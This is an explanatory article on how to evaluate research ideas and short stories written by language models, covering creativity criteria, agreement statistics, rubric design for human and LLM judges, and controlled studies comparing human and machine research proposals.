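# How to evaluate the quality of ideas and stories written by language models

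## What is being judged and how judges are compared

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and write new text on request. People use them to suggest research ideas and write fiction, among other things. Because a model can write both faster than anyone can read them, someone has to work out which ideas are worth pursuing and which stories are worth reading. Developers need the same judgements to compare models or to train a model to write better.

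Tests can check a program and a computer can verify a formal proof, but research ideas and stories can't be checked this way. Judges usually see a research idea before anyone has run the experiment, and no experiment could settle whether a story is good.

### Why competent judges disagree

Even experts often disagree about how good an idea is. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with at least five years in the relevant field to score about 300 product ideas that LLM-based systems had generated from patents. They all used the same rubric, a written list of criteria with a scale and a description of what each score means. Agreement on exact scores was often near zero, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. In one field, agreement on whether customers need the product was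 −0.23, below chance.

Still, each expert seems to have kept to a standard, though the standards differed. When Hirota and colleagues gave a language model samples of one expert's past scores, it usually predicted that expert's other scores better than a model given samples from different experts. The experts overlapped more on the simpler question of which ideas each had put in the top half, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The overlap measure divides the number of ideas both experts picked by the number either picked, so two people who each chose half the ideas at random would already score about a third.

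Reviewers of research ideas also disagree, as do readers of fiction. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, pooled five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, then worked out which textual features each reader tended to reward. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, favoured readable and stylistically rich prose, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about thematic development and variation in rhetoric and feeling. Readers from different groups can therefore give the same story opposite marks without either being mistaken.

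How much people disagree depends on what they are judging. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agreement among three annotators averaged 0.40 across six story criteria, ranging from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), reports agreement of 0.72 for a scale of psychological depth. The two studies used different statistics, so the size of the gap means little, but low agreement on stories is evidently not inevitable.

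### Creativity, novelty and usefulness

Most research on the subject starts from psychology's standard definition of creativity, which requires a creative product to be both original and effective. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced and restated this definition in 2012. It requires effectiveness because originality alone is easy to produce. A random string of letters may be new without being effective, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) cites Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". The two requirements are also called novelty and value or, most plainly, novelty and usefulness. Novelty is how far a work differs from a stated body of earlier work. Usefulness is whether the work achieves its purpose.

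In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden adds a third condition, surprise. She calls people creative if they can produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. She describes three strengths of surprise: something merely unlikely, like an outsider winning the Derby; an idea that turns out to fit a familiar style, although nobody had noticed; and an idea that seemed impossible until someone had it. She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A twelve-year-old who compares sleep to knitting without having read *Macbeth* has had an idea that is new only to the child. Anyone assessing a research idea wants it to be new in history, but a judge who hasn't read the earlier work can easily confuse the two kinds.

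Philosophers still disagree about whether something must be valuable to be creative. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird hold that an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it killed its victims too quickly to torture them. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute, because someone choosing which project to fund needs to know how useful each one would be, even if creativity doesn't require usefulness.

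A research proposal might be to catch a chatbot's factual errors by asking it the same question in six languages and comparing the answers. It is novel if no earlier paper has done this or something close to it, and surprising if specialists would not have expected it from the literature. It is useful if it would make good research, which depends on at least two things. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates feasibility (whether someone could carry out the steps) from value (how important the contribution would be). The proposal might be feasible but have little value.

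A story has a different purpose, so it is judged by a different standard. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) told raters to judge novelty by whether the core idea was fresh or a rehash of overused ones, and surprise by whether the story took a turn that broke the reader's expectations. A story's usefulness is its value to readers, meaning whether it interests them, moves them and is worth their time. But studies define the term differently, so two usefulness scores may measure quite different things. Tutone and colleagues used "usefulness" only for whether the story answered the writing prompt, and put the reader's experience under "value". *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) puts feasibility and functionality under usefulness, and artistry and joy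 under a separate "hedonic" heading.

### Who or what does the judging

People are the obvious judges. They may be specialists, working writers or ordinary readers, and for fiction they are also the audience. But they are slow and expensive, and researchers rarely get as many ratings as they would like. Tutone and colleagues recruited 115 volunteers to rate 200 short stories, half written by people and half by language models. They collected 441 evaluations, about 2.2 per story, so one unusually harsh reader could greatly change a story's average.

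Formulas compute a score from the text itself. For example, perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts each next word, and the Creativity Index measures how much of a text does not repeat phrases already on the web. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compares several such measures. A formula gives the same text the same score every time, but a human panel may not. However, these formulas measure wording and sentence structure rather than whether a plot is fresh.

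An LLM judge is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to score or compare works. Tutone and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one story and one criterion at a time and asked it for a whole-number score from 1 to 5 and a short justification. Such a judge costs little and doesn't get tired, but it has faults, including self-preference, the tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It also depends on someone being able to put the criterion into words. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts for about 1,200 concepts and a second model work out the rule from the labels. Even stronger models seemed unlikely to work out the rule for some concepts, such as "comic voice". Yet people agreed moderately or well on 76 percent of the concepts on which the models failed, so readers can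 agree on a quality even when it is hard to describe in a prompt.

### Scoring one work or comparing two

In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one item at a time on a scale. This format is quick, needs only one verdict per item, and can show that every story in a batch is poor. But the numbers have no fixed meaning, so one rater may give a story a 4 and another may give it a 3. Some judges also hardly use the scale. The Llama judge gave a perfect 5 to all 100 machine stories on six of the 11 criteria, including originality and overall creativity, so those scores could not be used to tell the stories apart.

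Pairwise comparison asks the judge to choose the better of two items, sometimes with a tie as a third option. A strict judge and a lenient one can agree on the choice because neither has to assign a score. But a preference between two works does not show whether either is worth reading, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, so 100 stories make 4,950 pairs. The order of presentation can also affect the result, so careful studies show each pair in both orders.

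### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to compare two judges is percent agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict, but it can be badly misleading. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives the example of an observer who answers "no" to every item. If a colleague says "no" to 80 items out of 100, the two agree 80 percent of the time, even if the first observer never looked at the items.

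Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the largest value that difference could have:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce. The observer who always answers "no" gets 0. Suppose two raters read the same 100 stories and mark each one "creative" or "not creative". Each rater marks 60 as creative, and they give the same label to 70 of the 100.

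| | Rater B: creative | Rater B: not creative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: creative** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Rater A: not creative** | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the raters had ignored the stories and given their verdicts at random, both would have said "creative" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of them and "not creative" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / 0.48, about 0.38. On the verbal scale that Bland prefers, 0.21 to 0.40 counts as "fair". Even 100 stories give only a rough estimate of kappa, since his formula for the margin of error gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.56, which runs from "poor" to "moderate".

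Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If both raters had called 80 stories creative and still agreed on 70, chance agreement would have been 0.68 and kappa only 0.06. This makes it hard to compare kappas from different collections of stories.

Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers with verdicts from human experts. A judge with 85 percent agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance probably explains only part of the drop, because the percentage leaves out pairs that the human raters called a tie. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85 percent agreement would mean a kappa of 0.70.

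Krippendorff's alpha, the measure used for the near-zero figures for product ideas, extends the idea to more than two raters. It can also count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

The order of the items often matters more than their exact scores, and in those cases researchers use a rank correlation. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Spearman's version replaces each judge's scores with ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's version takes the share of pairs that both judges put in the same order and subtracts the share they put in opposite orders. If one judge ranks five stories 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, they differ on two of the ten pairs, so Kendall's figure is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Spearman's figure for the same rankings is 0.8, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

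Rank correlation ignores how harshly a judge scores. A judge who marks every story one point lower than a colleague has a rank correlation of 1 with that colleague and an exact agreement of zero. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, LLM ratings correlate strongly with human ratings when ranking whole story-writing systems, but only weakly or moderately on individual stories. Averaging a system's ratings over many stories cancels much of the error in individual ratings.

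A correlation near zero doesn't always count against a judge either. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark of seven machine-learning competitions in which novelty ratings had a Spearman correlation of −0.06 with how well the methods performed. Those ratings may still have been sound, because a new method can work badly.

### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is whether it captures the quality it is meant to capture. A judge that scored stories for surprise by counting their words would be perfectly reliable, because it would always give the same story the same score, but it would have almost no validity. Authors don't always distinguish the two terms. For example, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses "reliable" for agreement with human ratings, which is evidence about validity.

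Like the word-counter, real judges can be consistent without being valid. Norman and colleagues found two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose repeated verdicts agreed almost perfectly (0.95 or higher) even though the position of an answer heavily influenced them. When every pair is shown in both orders, each position should win half the time. Qwen was off by 19 percentage points and Gemini by about 12. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* reports the opposite problem in an LLM judge of creativity, which was only 40 percent consistent over three runs on the same item. A verdict that unstable cannot be a valid measure of any single work.

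Several judges may also agree because they share a mistake. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of legal texts, three LLM judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did (alpha 0.41 against 0.09 for comprehensiveness), but each judge correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the models were following a shared pattern of their own. That may well be right, but the average human score was itself unreliable. By a rough calculation, when three raters agree at only 0.09, even a flawless judge would be expected to correlate with their average at only about 0.5.

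LLM judges are usually tested on how often they match human verdicts, but a judge could often match them without considering the content of the answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that read only the surface form of two answers, and these reproduced 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench. The paper's alternative is to alter the texts deliberately and check how the verdicts change. Judges that scored at least 0.90 for holding steady when only the surface changed averaged 0.945 on that measure, but 0.319 for responding when the quality changed.

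## Choosing criteria and writing the rubric

Before a person or a model scores anything, someone has to decide what the score should measure and write that down in a rubric. That person picks the criteria, then decides whether to ask for one score or several, what kind of scale to use, what each level means and whether to combine the scores.

### Which criteria to include

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) found no consensus in earlier work on which criteria to use for evaluating stories. It proposed its own set, which includes coherence (how much the story makes sense), surprise (how surprising the ending is), engagement and complexity. Definitions of criteria are also often vague or inconsistent, which the survey *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024) calls a long-standing problem.

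Surprise is a good example of a criterion that needs a precise definition. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), real stories got much higher ratings than machine-generated ones for coherence, fairness and enjoyment, but surprise ratings didn't clearly separate the two groups. The paper suggests this is because a story can surprise people by misleading them cleverly or by making no sense. If a rubric scores only how surprising a story was, both kinds will earn points. It is safer to ask whether a turn was unexpected but still fitted what came before.

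The main criteria for research ideas are clearer, but they are easy to measure badly. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark that estimates a plan's feasibility from the citation record of the papers linked to each step. But a much-cited method may still be wrong for that step or incompatible with the next one.

### One score or several

A holistic rubric has one overall score, while an analytic rubric has a separate score for each criterion. Separate scores show a writer what to fix. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* recommends better measures of individual attributes rather than a single benchmark for "narrative quality".

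Separate scores don't always bring a judge closer to human opinion, though. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall scores with separate ones on student essays and on model responses to written instructions. On the responses, GPT-4o's overall score had a Kendall correlation of 0.54 with the human score. When the model answered a list of yes/no questions about each response in a single request, it strongly favoured "yes", and its answers had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's answers to the same questions. Asking each question in a separate request raised the correlation to 0.46. On the essays, neither format was consistently better.

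### Yes/no tests or graded scales

A yes/no test is easy to answer and count, but a graded scale can record more if judges agree on what separates a 3 from a 4.

There is little good evidence on the best number of levels for a scale. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered facts, tried scales of five to ten points on 30 samples. Its three LLM judges gave identical scores 40 percent of the time on the five-point scale and 34.5 percent on the six-point scale. But judges with fewer options will match more often by chance, and the test included no scales with fewer than five points. For a criterion with coarser outcomes, the benchmark uses only failure, partial success and success. It seems sensible to have no more levels than people can describe.

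How concrete a criterion is may matter more than the rating scale. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), LLM judges agreed with the majority of three experts 78 to 84 percent of the time on whether a research plan addressed its requirements, but only 50 to 66 percent on "clear execution."

### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) presents a rubric for short fiction made up entirely of yes/no questions. Its four headings come from the psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance's 1966 tests of creative thinking, which ask people, for instance, to list unusual uses for an object. The headings are fluency (how many ideas a person produces), flexibility (how varied they are), originality, and elaboration (how detailed they are).

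Eight writers, teachers and students of fiction proposed 126 ways to measure these qualities in a story, and the researchers grouped them into 14 tests. Some headings changed meaning in the process. Fluency, for example, now covers pacing and endings, which have little to do with the number of ideas.

To try out the tests, the team took 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, by authors including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from a one-sentence summary of each plot, then expanded it to within 200 words of the original's length. Ten new experts read the 48 stories in groups of four with the same plot, without knowing who had written them. Three experts read each group, answered every question about each story and gave a written reason for each answer, which produced 2,016 verdicts.

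The table gives the percentage of "yes" verdicts and the experts' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters.

| Heading | What the test looks for | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Parts that form a whole | 92 | 56 | 33 | 22 | 0.27 |
| | Well-judged pacing | 94 | 61 | 53 | 8 | 0.39 |
| | Balance of scene and summary | 92 | 58 | 50 | 8 | 0.27 |
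| | Skilled metaphor, idiom or allusion | 89 | 14 | 36 | 6 | 0.37 |
| | An ending the story has earned | 92 | 33 | 19 | 8 | 0.48 |
| Flexibility | Balance of inner life and action | 92 | 36 | 19 | 17 | 0.32 |
| | Varied, convincing viewpoints | 72 | 19 | 17 | 8 | 0.44 |
| | Turns that surprise and fit | 89 | 31 | 19 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Originality | Original form | 64 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0.41 |
| | No clichés | 92 | 19 | 44 | 3 | 0.40 |
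| | An idea new to an average reader | 75 | 11 | 19 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Elaboration | A world believable to the senses | 94 | 58 | 42 | 17 | 0.33 |
| | Characters as complex as they need to be | 61 | 17 | 17 | 8 | 0.31 |
| | Meaning below the surface | 89 | 6 | 11 | 3 | 0.66 |
| **Average** | | **85** | **30** | **28** | **9** | **0.41** |

The *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 of the 14 tests on average, and Claude's passed about four. All three models are now years out of date, so these pass rates don't show how current models would do. The comparison was also hard for any writer, because a leading magazine had already selected the human stories.

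The experts agreed moderately, on average, on single tests. They agreed more closely on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69 between their totals. Some of that agreement arose because the professional stories scored so far above the rest, so experts might agree much less on the totals of stories of similar quality.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the three models as judges, asking them the same questions. The models' average kappa with the experts' majority verdict was between −0.01 and 0.04, so their agreement was no better than chance. The best result on any test was GPT-4's 0.31 for clichés. These results are just as old, but the newer Llama judge that Tutone and colleagues tested did no better on surprise, where its scores for human-written stories had a Kendall correlation of 0.01 with readers' scores.

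The tests have weaknesses too. Pacing and the balance of scene and summary have almost the same pass rates in every column, so a story may well lose two points for one fault. The tests also reflect the tastes of Western literary fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that a story may score lower because it keeps to one viewpoint or works within a traditional form.

### What each level says

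Each level of a graded scale needs a description, but judges may not follow the descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested this by numbering the levels in reverse while keeping their meanings. If a judge relied only on the descriptions, its new scores, converted back to the original scale, should agree with its earlier ones as well as when it repeats the original task. Agreement was clearly lower than on a repeat in 25 of the 35 combinations of judge and test set, and no higher in the other 10. LLM judges' scores evidently depend partly on the numbers themselves.

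Judges can apply the same rubric with different severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a 1,000-point scale, using the same instructions. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average, even though all 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Correcting each model's scores for its average error on 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160.

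Scored examples sometimes help a judge decide which level to assign. Huynh and colleagues added three examples and some context to a rubric for word choice in essays. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.51. On the instruction-following task, the additions made little difference, possibly because the examples answered different questions from the responses being judged. An example story written for another prompt may help just as little.

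Another option is to find the rubric clauses on which judges disagree and rewrite them. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) did this with five LLM judges. For news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Anyone revising a rubric therefore needs some human scores to check it against.

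### Combining the scores

An average lets a strength in one criterion make up for a weakness in another, which is sometimes absurd. An idea that someone has already published doesn't become more worth pursuing because it is easy to carry out. One solution is to set a minimum on the criteria that matter most and average the rest. Another is to call one work better only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Huynh and colleagues used this rule, known as Pareto dominance, for essays. It needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs undecided.

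Asking for an overall score leaves the rater to decide how much each criterion counts. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) quotes an earlier observation that reviewers given the same instructions still weight criteria differently, which researchers call commensuration bias. Some criteria may hardly affect the score. When Chenglei Si and colleagues asked experts to rate research ideas, feasibility had almost no relation to the overall score.

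The 2018 paper's remedy is to work out one rule from everybody's reviews. The rule turns criterion scores into an overall score, never lowers the result when a criterion score rises, and comes as close as possible to the overall scores that reviewers gave. It then replaces them. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses a community-wide rule to find unusual reviews, with this measure:

commensuration bias = |score predicted by the rule − reviewer's overall score|

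If the rule predicts 7 and the reviewer gave 3, the bias is 4. A large bias is a reason to reread the review, because the reviewer may have odd priorities or may have spotted a fatal flaw that no criterion covered.

LLM judges have the same problem. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' scores on individual criteria explained only part of the variation in their overall verdicts, from 10 percent for a DeepSeek model to 74 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The paper attributes the rest to considerations outside the rubric, though random variation would have the same effect.

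Even a fixed formula can mislead people who see only the total, because the total can hide criteria on which the lower-scoring texts did better. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three undergraduates scored six student essays and 24 LLM essays, all in Korean, on 16 criteria. The LLM essays scored 18.35 points higher out of 100, mostly because of formal features and organisation. Yet the student essays had the highest or joint-highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing. The raters agreed only weakly on those three criteria, so the student essays' lead there is uncertain.

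### Rubrics written for each prompt

A fixed rubric can't cover everything a prompt might require. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write five criteria for each of 1,239 prompts, which range from novel outlines to legal opinions. Each criterion has a description and scoring guidance for five bands of a ten-point scale (1–2, 3–4 and so on). A judge model scores the response on each criterion, and the final score is the average.

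The team tested the method on 300 prompts for which five trained annotators had compared pairs of responses. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, prompt-specific criteria matched the human choice 87 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for one fixed rubric. With ChatGPT-4o, the figures were 79 and 69 percent. Surprisingly, fixed rubrics that experts had written for each field of writing did worst, at 59 percent with Claude and 40 percent with ChatGPT-4o. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of tasks within each field. The test covered every kind of writing in the benchmark, so none of these figures is specific to fiction.

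When each prompt has its own generated rubric, an 8 on one prompt is no longer comparable to an 8 on another. Stronger models tended to score higher on criteria about style, format and length than overall, so a rubric with more of these criteria may give the same model a higher average. With more than a thousand rubrics, it is also hard to notice what the generating model left out.

A compromise is to score each piece on both prompt-specific criteria and general quality, as *R2-Write* (2026) does. Three experts agreed with about 89 percent of its LLM judges' evaluations of creative writing. But the experts were reviewing the judges' scores and reasons, and it is easier to accept a plausible score than to arrive at it independently.

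### Two rubrics worked through

In the first example, a judge scores the novelty of a research idea. Before scoring, the judge lists the ten closest earlier papers and writes down the question and method of the closest one.

| Score | Compared with the listed papers |
|---|---|
| 1 | One of them asked the same question and used the same method. |
| 2 | The question and method are the same as in one of them. Only the data, model or setting differs. |
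| 3 | The question is the same and the method relies on the same principle, but one step differs, and the proposal explains why this should change the result. |
| 4 | The question is new to the list, or no listed paper has applied this principle to it. |
| 5 | Both the question and the principle are new to the list. |

The earlier proposal to check a chatbot's answers in six languages would score a 3 if the closest paper asked each question ten times in English and flagged answers that kept changing. Both methods rely on disagreement between answers, which rules out a 4. The proposal scores a 3 because it includes a reason to expect a different result, which is that a mistake learned from English web pages could come up every time in English and never in Korean. A judge who overlooked this reason might give a 2, since a language looks like just another setting. If someone later finds a paper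 that already compared languages, the score drops to 1.

The score depends on the list as much as on the idea. Zhang and colleagues' system also compares ideas with the ten closest papers it can find. On 32 ideas, it matched expert labels 81 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.59.

The second rubric is for a short story. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 on each line and quotes a sentence in support.

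| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Events contradict each other | One gap to excuse | Each event follows from something on the page |
| Turn | None, or one from nowhere | Prepared but predictable | Unexpected, and earlier details support it |
| Characters | All exist only to serve the plot | One has wants of their own | Every main character does |
| Voice | Everyone sounds the same | Distinct, with lapses | A reader could name the speaker without help |
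| Interest | I would have stopped reading | I was glad to finish it | I would pass it on to a friend |

In an invented story, a widower asks a piano tuner to leave one key flat because his wife always complained about it. The tuner fixes it out of habit. That night he opens the piano to put the key out of tune again and ruins three others. The plot is coherent (2), and the last scene is unexpected but well prepared (2). The widower wants something, while the tuner is there only to fix the key (1). Both of them speak in the narrator's polished sentences (0). The reader was glad to finish it (1). The total is 6 out of 10.

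### How a rubric can still go wrong

A reader who loved the last scene might give the piano story a 2 on every criterion, including voice. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in human ratings in 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly has its LLM judges score one criterion at a time to avoid the effect.

Scoring each criterion in a separate request seems to help. Sunkavalli measured how closely a judge's criterion scores moved together beyond what the quality of the essays could explain. The median correlation across six cheap models was 0.31 with all the criteria in one request and 0.16 with a separate request for each. People's scores also move together in this way. Sunkavalli compared models with trained human raters on the same English essays and found no credible evidence that the models were worse in this respect.

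Scoring each criterion separately doesn't reveal a flaw that no criterion covers. The piano story scores 6 in total, with 0 for voice because its characters all talk alike. Suppose a second story scores 2 for voice and 1 on each of the other four lines, so the two stories tie. Without the voice line, the piano story would win by 6 to 4, and the scores wouldn't show that its characters all sound the same.

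The Torrance Test of Creative Writing has this gap. Two of its ten experts said it needed a test for consistent voice and diction, and one added that these often reveal a weak story. Chakrabarty and colleagues learned this by asking the experts what the tests had missed, a question that is easy to add to the end of any rubric.

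## Asking experts to rate research ideas

The most direct way to judge a research idea, short of carrying it out, is to ask people who work in the field. Developers also check formulas and LLM judges against experts' ratings, so mistakes in the ratings carry over to both.

It is hard to collect expert ratings that reflect only the quality of the ideas. Suppose a professor reads ten proposals from students and ten from a language model, and gives the model's higher marks. The model's ideas may be better, or it may have picked fashionable topics, written more neatly, or filled in details that the students thought too obvious to mention. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a year-long experiment designed to rule out such alternative explanations. The machine ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, so the scores are out of date,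 but anyone planning a similar comparison can still copy the procedure.

### Making the proposals comparable

The team limited the study to prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions rather than retraining it. Prompting ideas need little computing power, so other researchers could carry them out in a follow-up study. The study covered seven topics, including bias, coding and factual accuracy.

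Forty-nine researchers each chose a topic and wrote one proposal, and the team's LLM system wrote one on the same topic for each of them. Eleven people chose factual accuracy, for example, so the system also wrote eleven proposals on it. Without this matching, a preference for certain topics could have looked like a preference for human or machine ideas.

The people and the system worked from the same instructions, example and template, which had fields for the title, problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style (style normalisation), and Si checked that each human proposal had kept all its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the machine ones were right half the time, no better than chance.

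The system wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and picked the best through a tournament of paired comparisons. Si also chose 49 ideas by hand, to see how good the system's ideas would look if they were selected better. The system had picked only 17 of these.

Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced each proposal. Nearly all of them had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. Two to four people read each proposal, and they spent an average of 32 minutes on each review. Reviewers received at least one human and one machine proposal each, but never their own idea or one from their own institution. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on five criteria and explained each score in writing.

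### Testing the result in three ways

The table shows the average score over all reviews.

| Criterion | Human ideas | Machine ideas | Machine ideas chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The machine ideas scored 0.8 points higher for novelty on average. That is less than half the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how widely they vary), so the two groups overlapped a great deal. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen review of a machine idea would have a higher novelty score than one of a human idea about 62 percent of the time.

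A gap like this can also be due to chance. Significance tests estimate how likely a gap this large would be if there were no real difference. The result depends on what counts as one piece of evidence, and Si and colleagues tried three options.

Counting each review separately gives the most data, with 119 reviews of human ideas and 109 of machine ideas. By this method, the machine ideas were significantly more novel and more exciting. But three reviews of the same proposal aren't independent evidence about machine ideas, because one brilliant proposal would raise all three scores.

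The team therefore also averaged the reviews of each idea, which left 49 data points in each group. The difference in novelty was still significant (4.86 against 5.62, p = 0.03), but the difference in excitement no longer was (p = 0.08).

A lenient reviewer who happened to receive more machine proposals would also raise the machine average. To account for this, the team took the 70 reviewers who had scored both kinds and subtracted each reviewer's average for human ideas from their average for machine ideas. The mean difference in novelty was 0.94 points, and the differences in novelty and excitement were both significant again.

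The difference in novelty is the study's main finding because it was significant in all three tests. The human ideas and the ideas the system picked itself did not differ significantly in any test on feasibility, expected effectiveness or the overall score. The hand-picked ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on excitement in all three tests, and on the overall score in two.

Reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement, 0.73 with novelty and 0.64 with expected effectiveness, but only 0.10 with feasibility. The feasibility score is therefore a better guide than the overall score to which project a student could finish by summer. Experts may still care about feasibility in general, because prompting projects are mostly cheap and quick, and perhaps few of these ideas were impractical enough to lower their overall scores.

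### What the controls left open

The machine proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. Style normalisation was meant to keep all the content, so it couldn't remove differences in the amount of it. Reviewers may well take a longer experiment plan as a sign of more careful thought. A strict word limit for everyone would reduce this problem. Without one, researchers can check whether longer proposals score higher within each group.

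The study compared a fairly ordinary idea from each expert with ideas selected as the best of a very large batch from the system. Thirty-seven of the 49 experts came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 percent of ideas they had worked on. They had ten days and spent about five and a half hours on the task, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. Comparing them this way is reasonable for someone deciding whether to ask a colleague or run the system, but it can't show whether the system could beat a researcher's best idea of the year.

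The result of such a comparison can depend on how hard the human authors try. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues gave one human specialist and three AI assistants a title, a background paragraph and a goal for each of eight research projects. Each wrote a one-page plan. Four faculty members or senior postdocs scored the plans blind, giving the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. But the reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects. A few unusually thin plans pulled the human average down, especially one on gravitational waves that scored 2.4.

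Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the score of the human plan and the machines' lead over it. Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because the lead is the machine score minus the human score. If the machines had scored the same on every project, the correlation would have been −1 no matter why the human scores varied.

The physics study also shows how blinding can fail. All the plans had the same layout, and ChatGPT had corrected the grammar and spelling in the human ones, but the reviewers still correctly identified 79 percent of the machine plans and 72 percent of the human plans. They treated citations, insider jargon and the word "we" as signs of a person, and tidy five-step structures and round-number timelines as signs of a machine. Some of their answers were guesses, such as when one reviewer chose "AI" for a plan because they had "already selected two humans."

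Si and colleagues' full rewriting may hide more clues to who wrote a plan than a grammar check does, although their test of it was small. Rewriting can't hide every clue, because some, such as a realistic timeline or a reference to an obscure instrument, are part of the content. It is worth asking reviewers to guess whether a person or a machine wrote each plan, and publishing how often they were right. They should guess after scoring, not before as in the physics study, because a reviewer who has just decided that a machine wrote a plan may score it differently.

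### How far reviewers agree

To measure agreement between reviewers, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half's scores put those ideas on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

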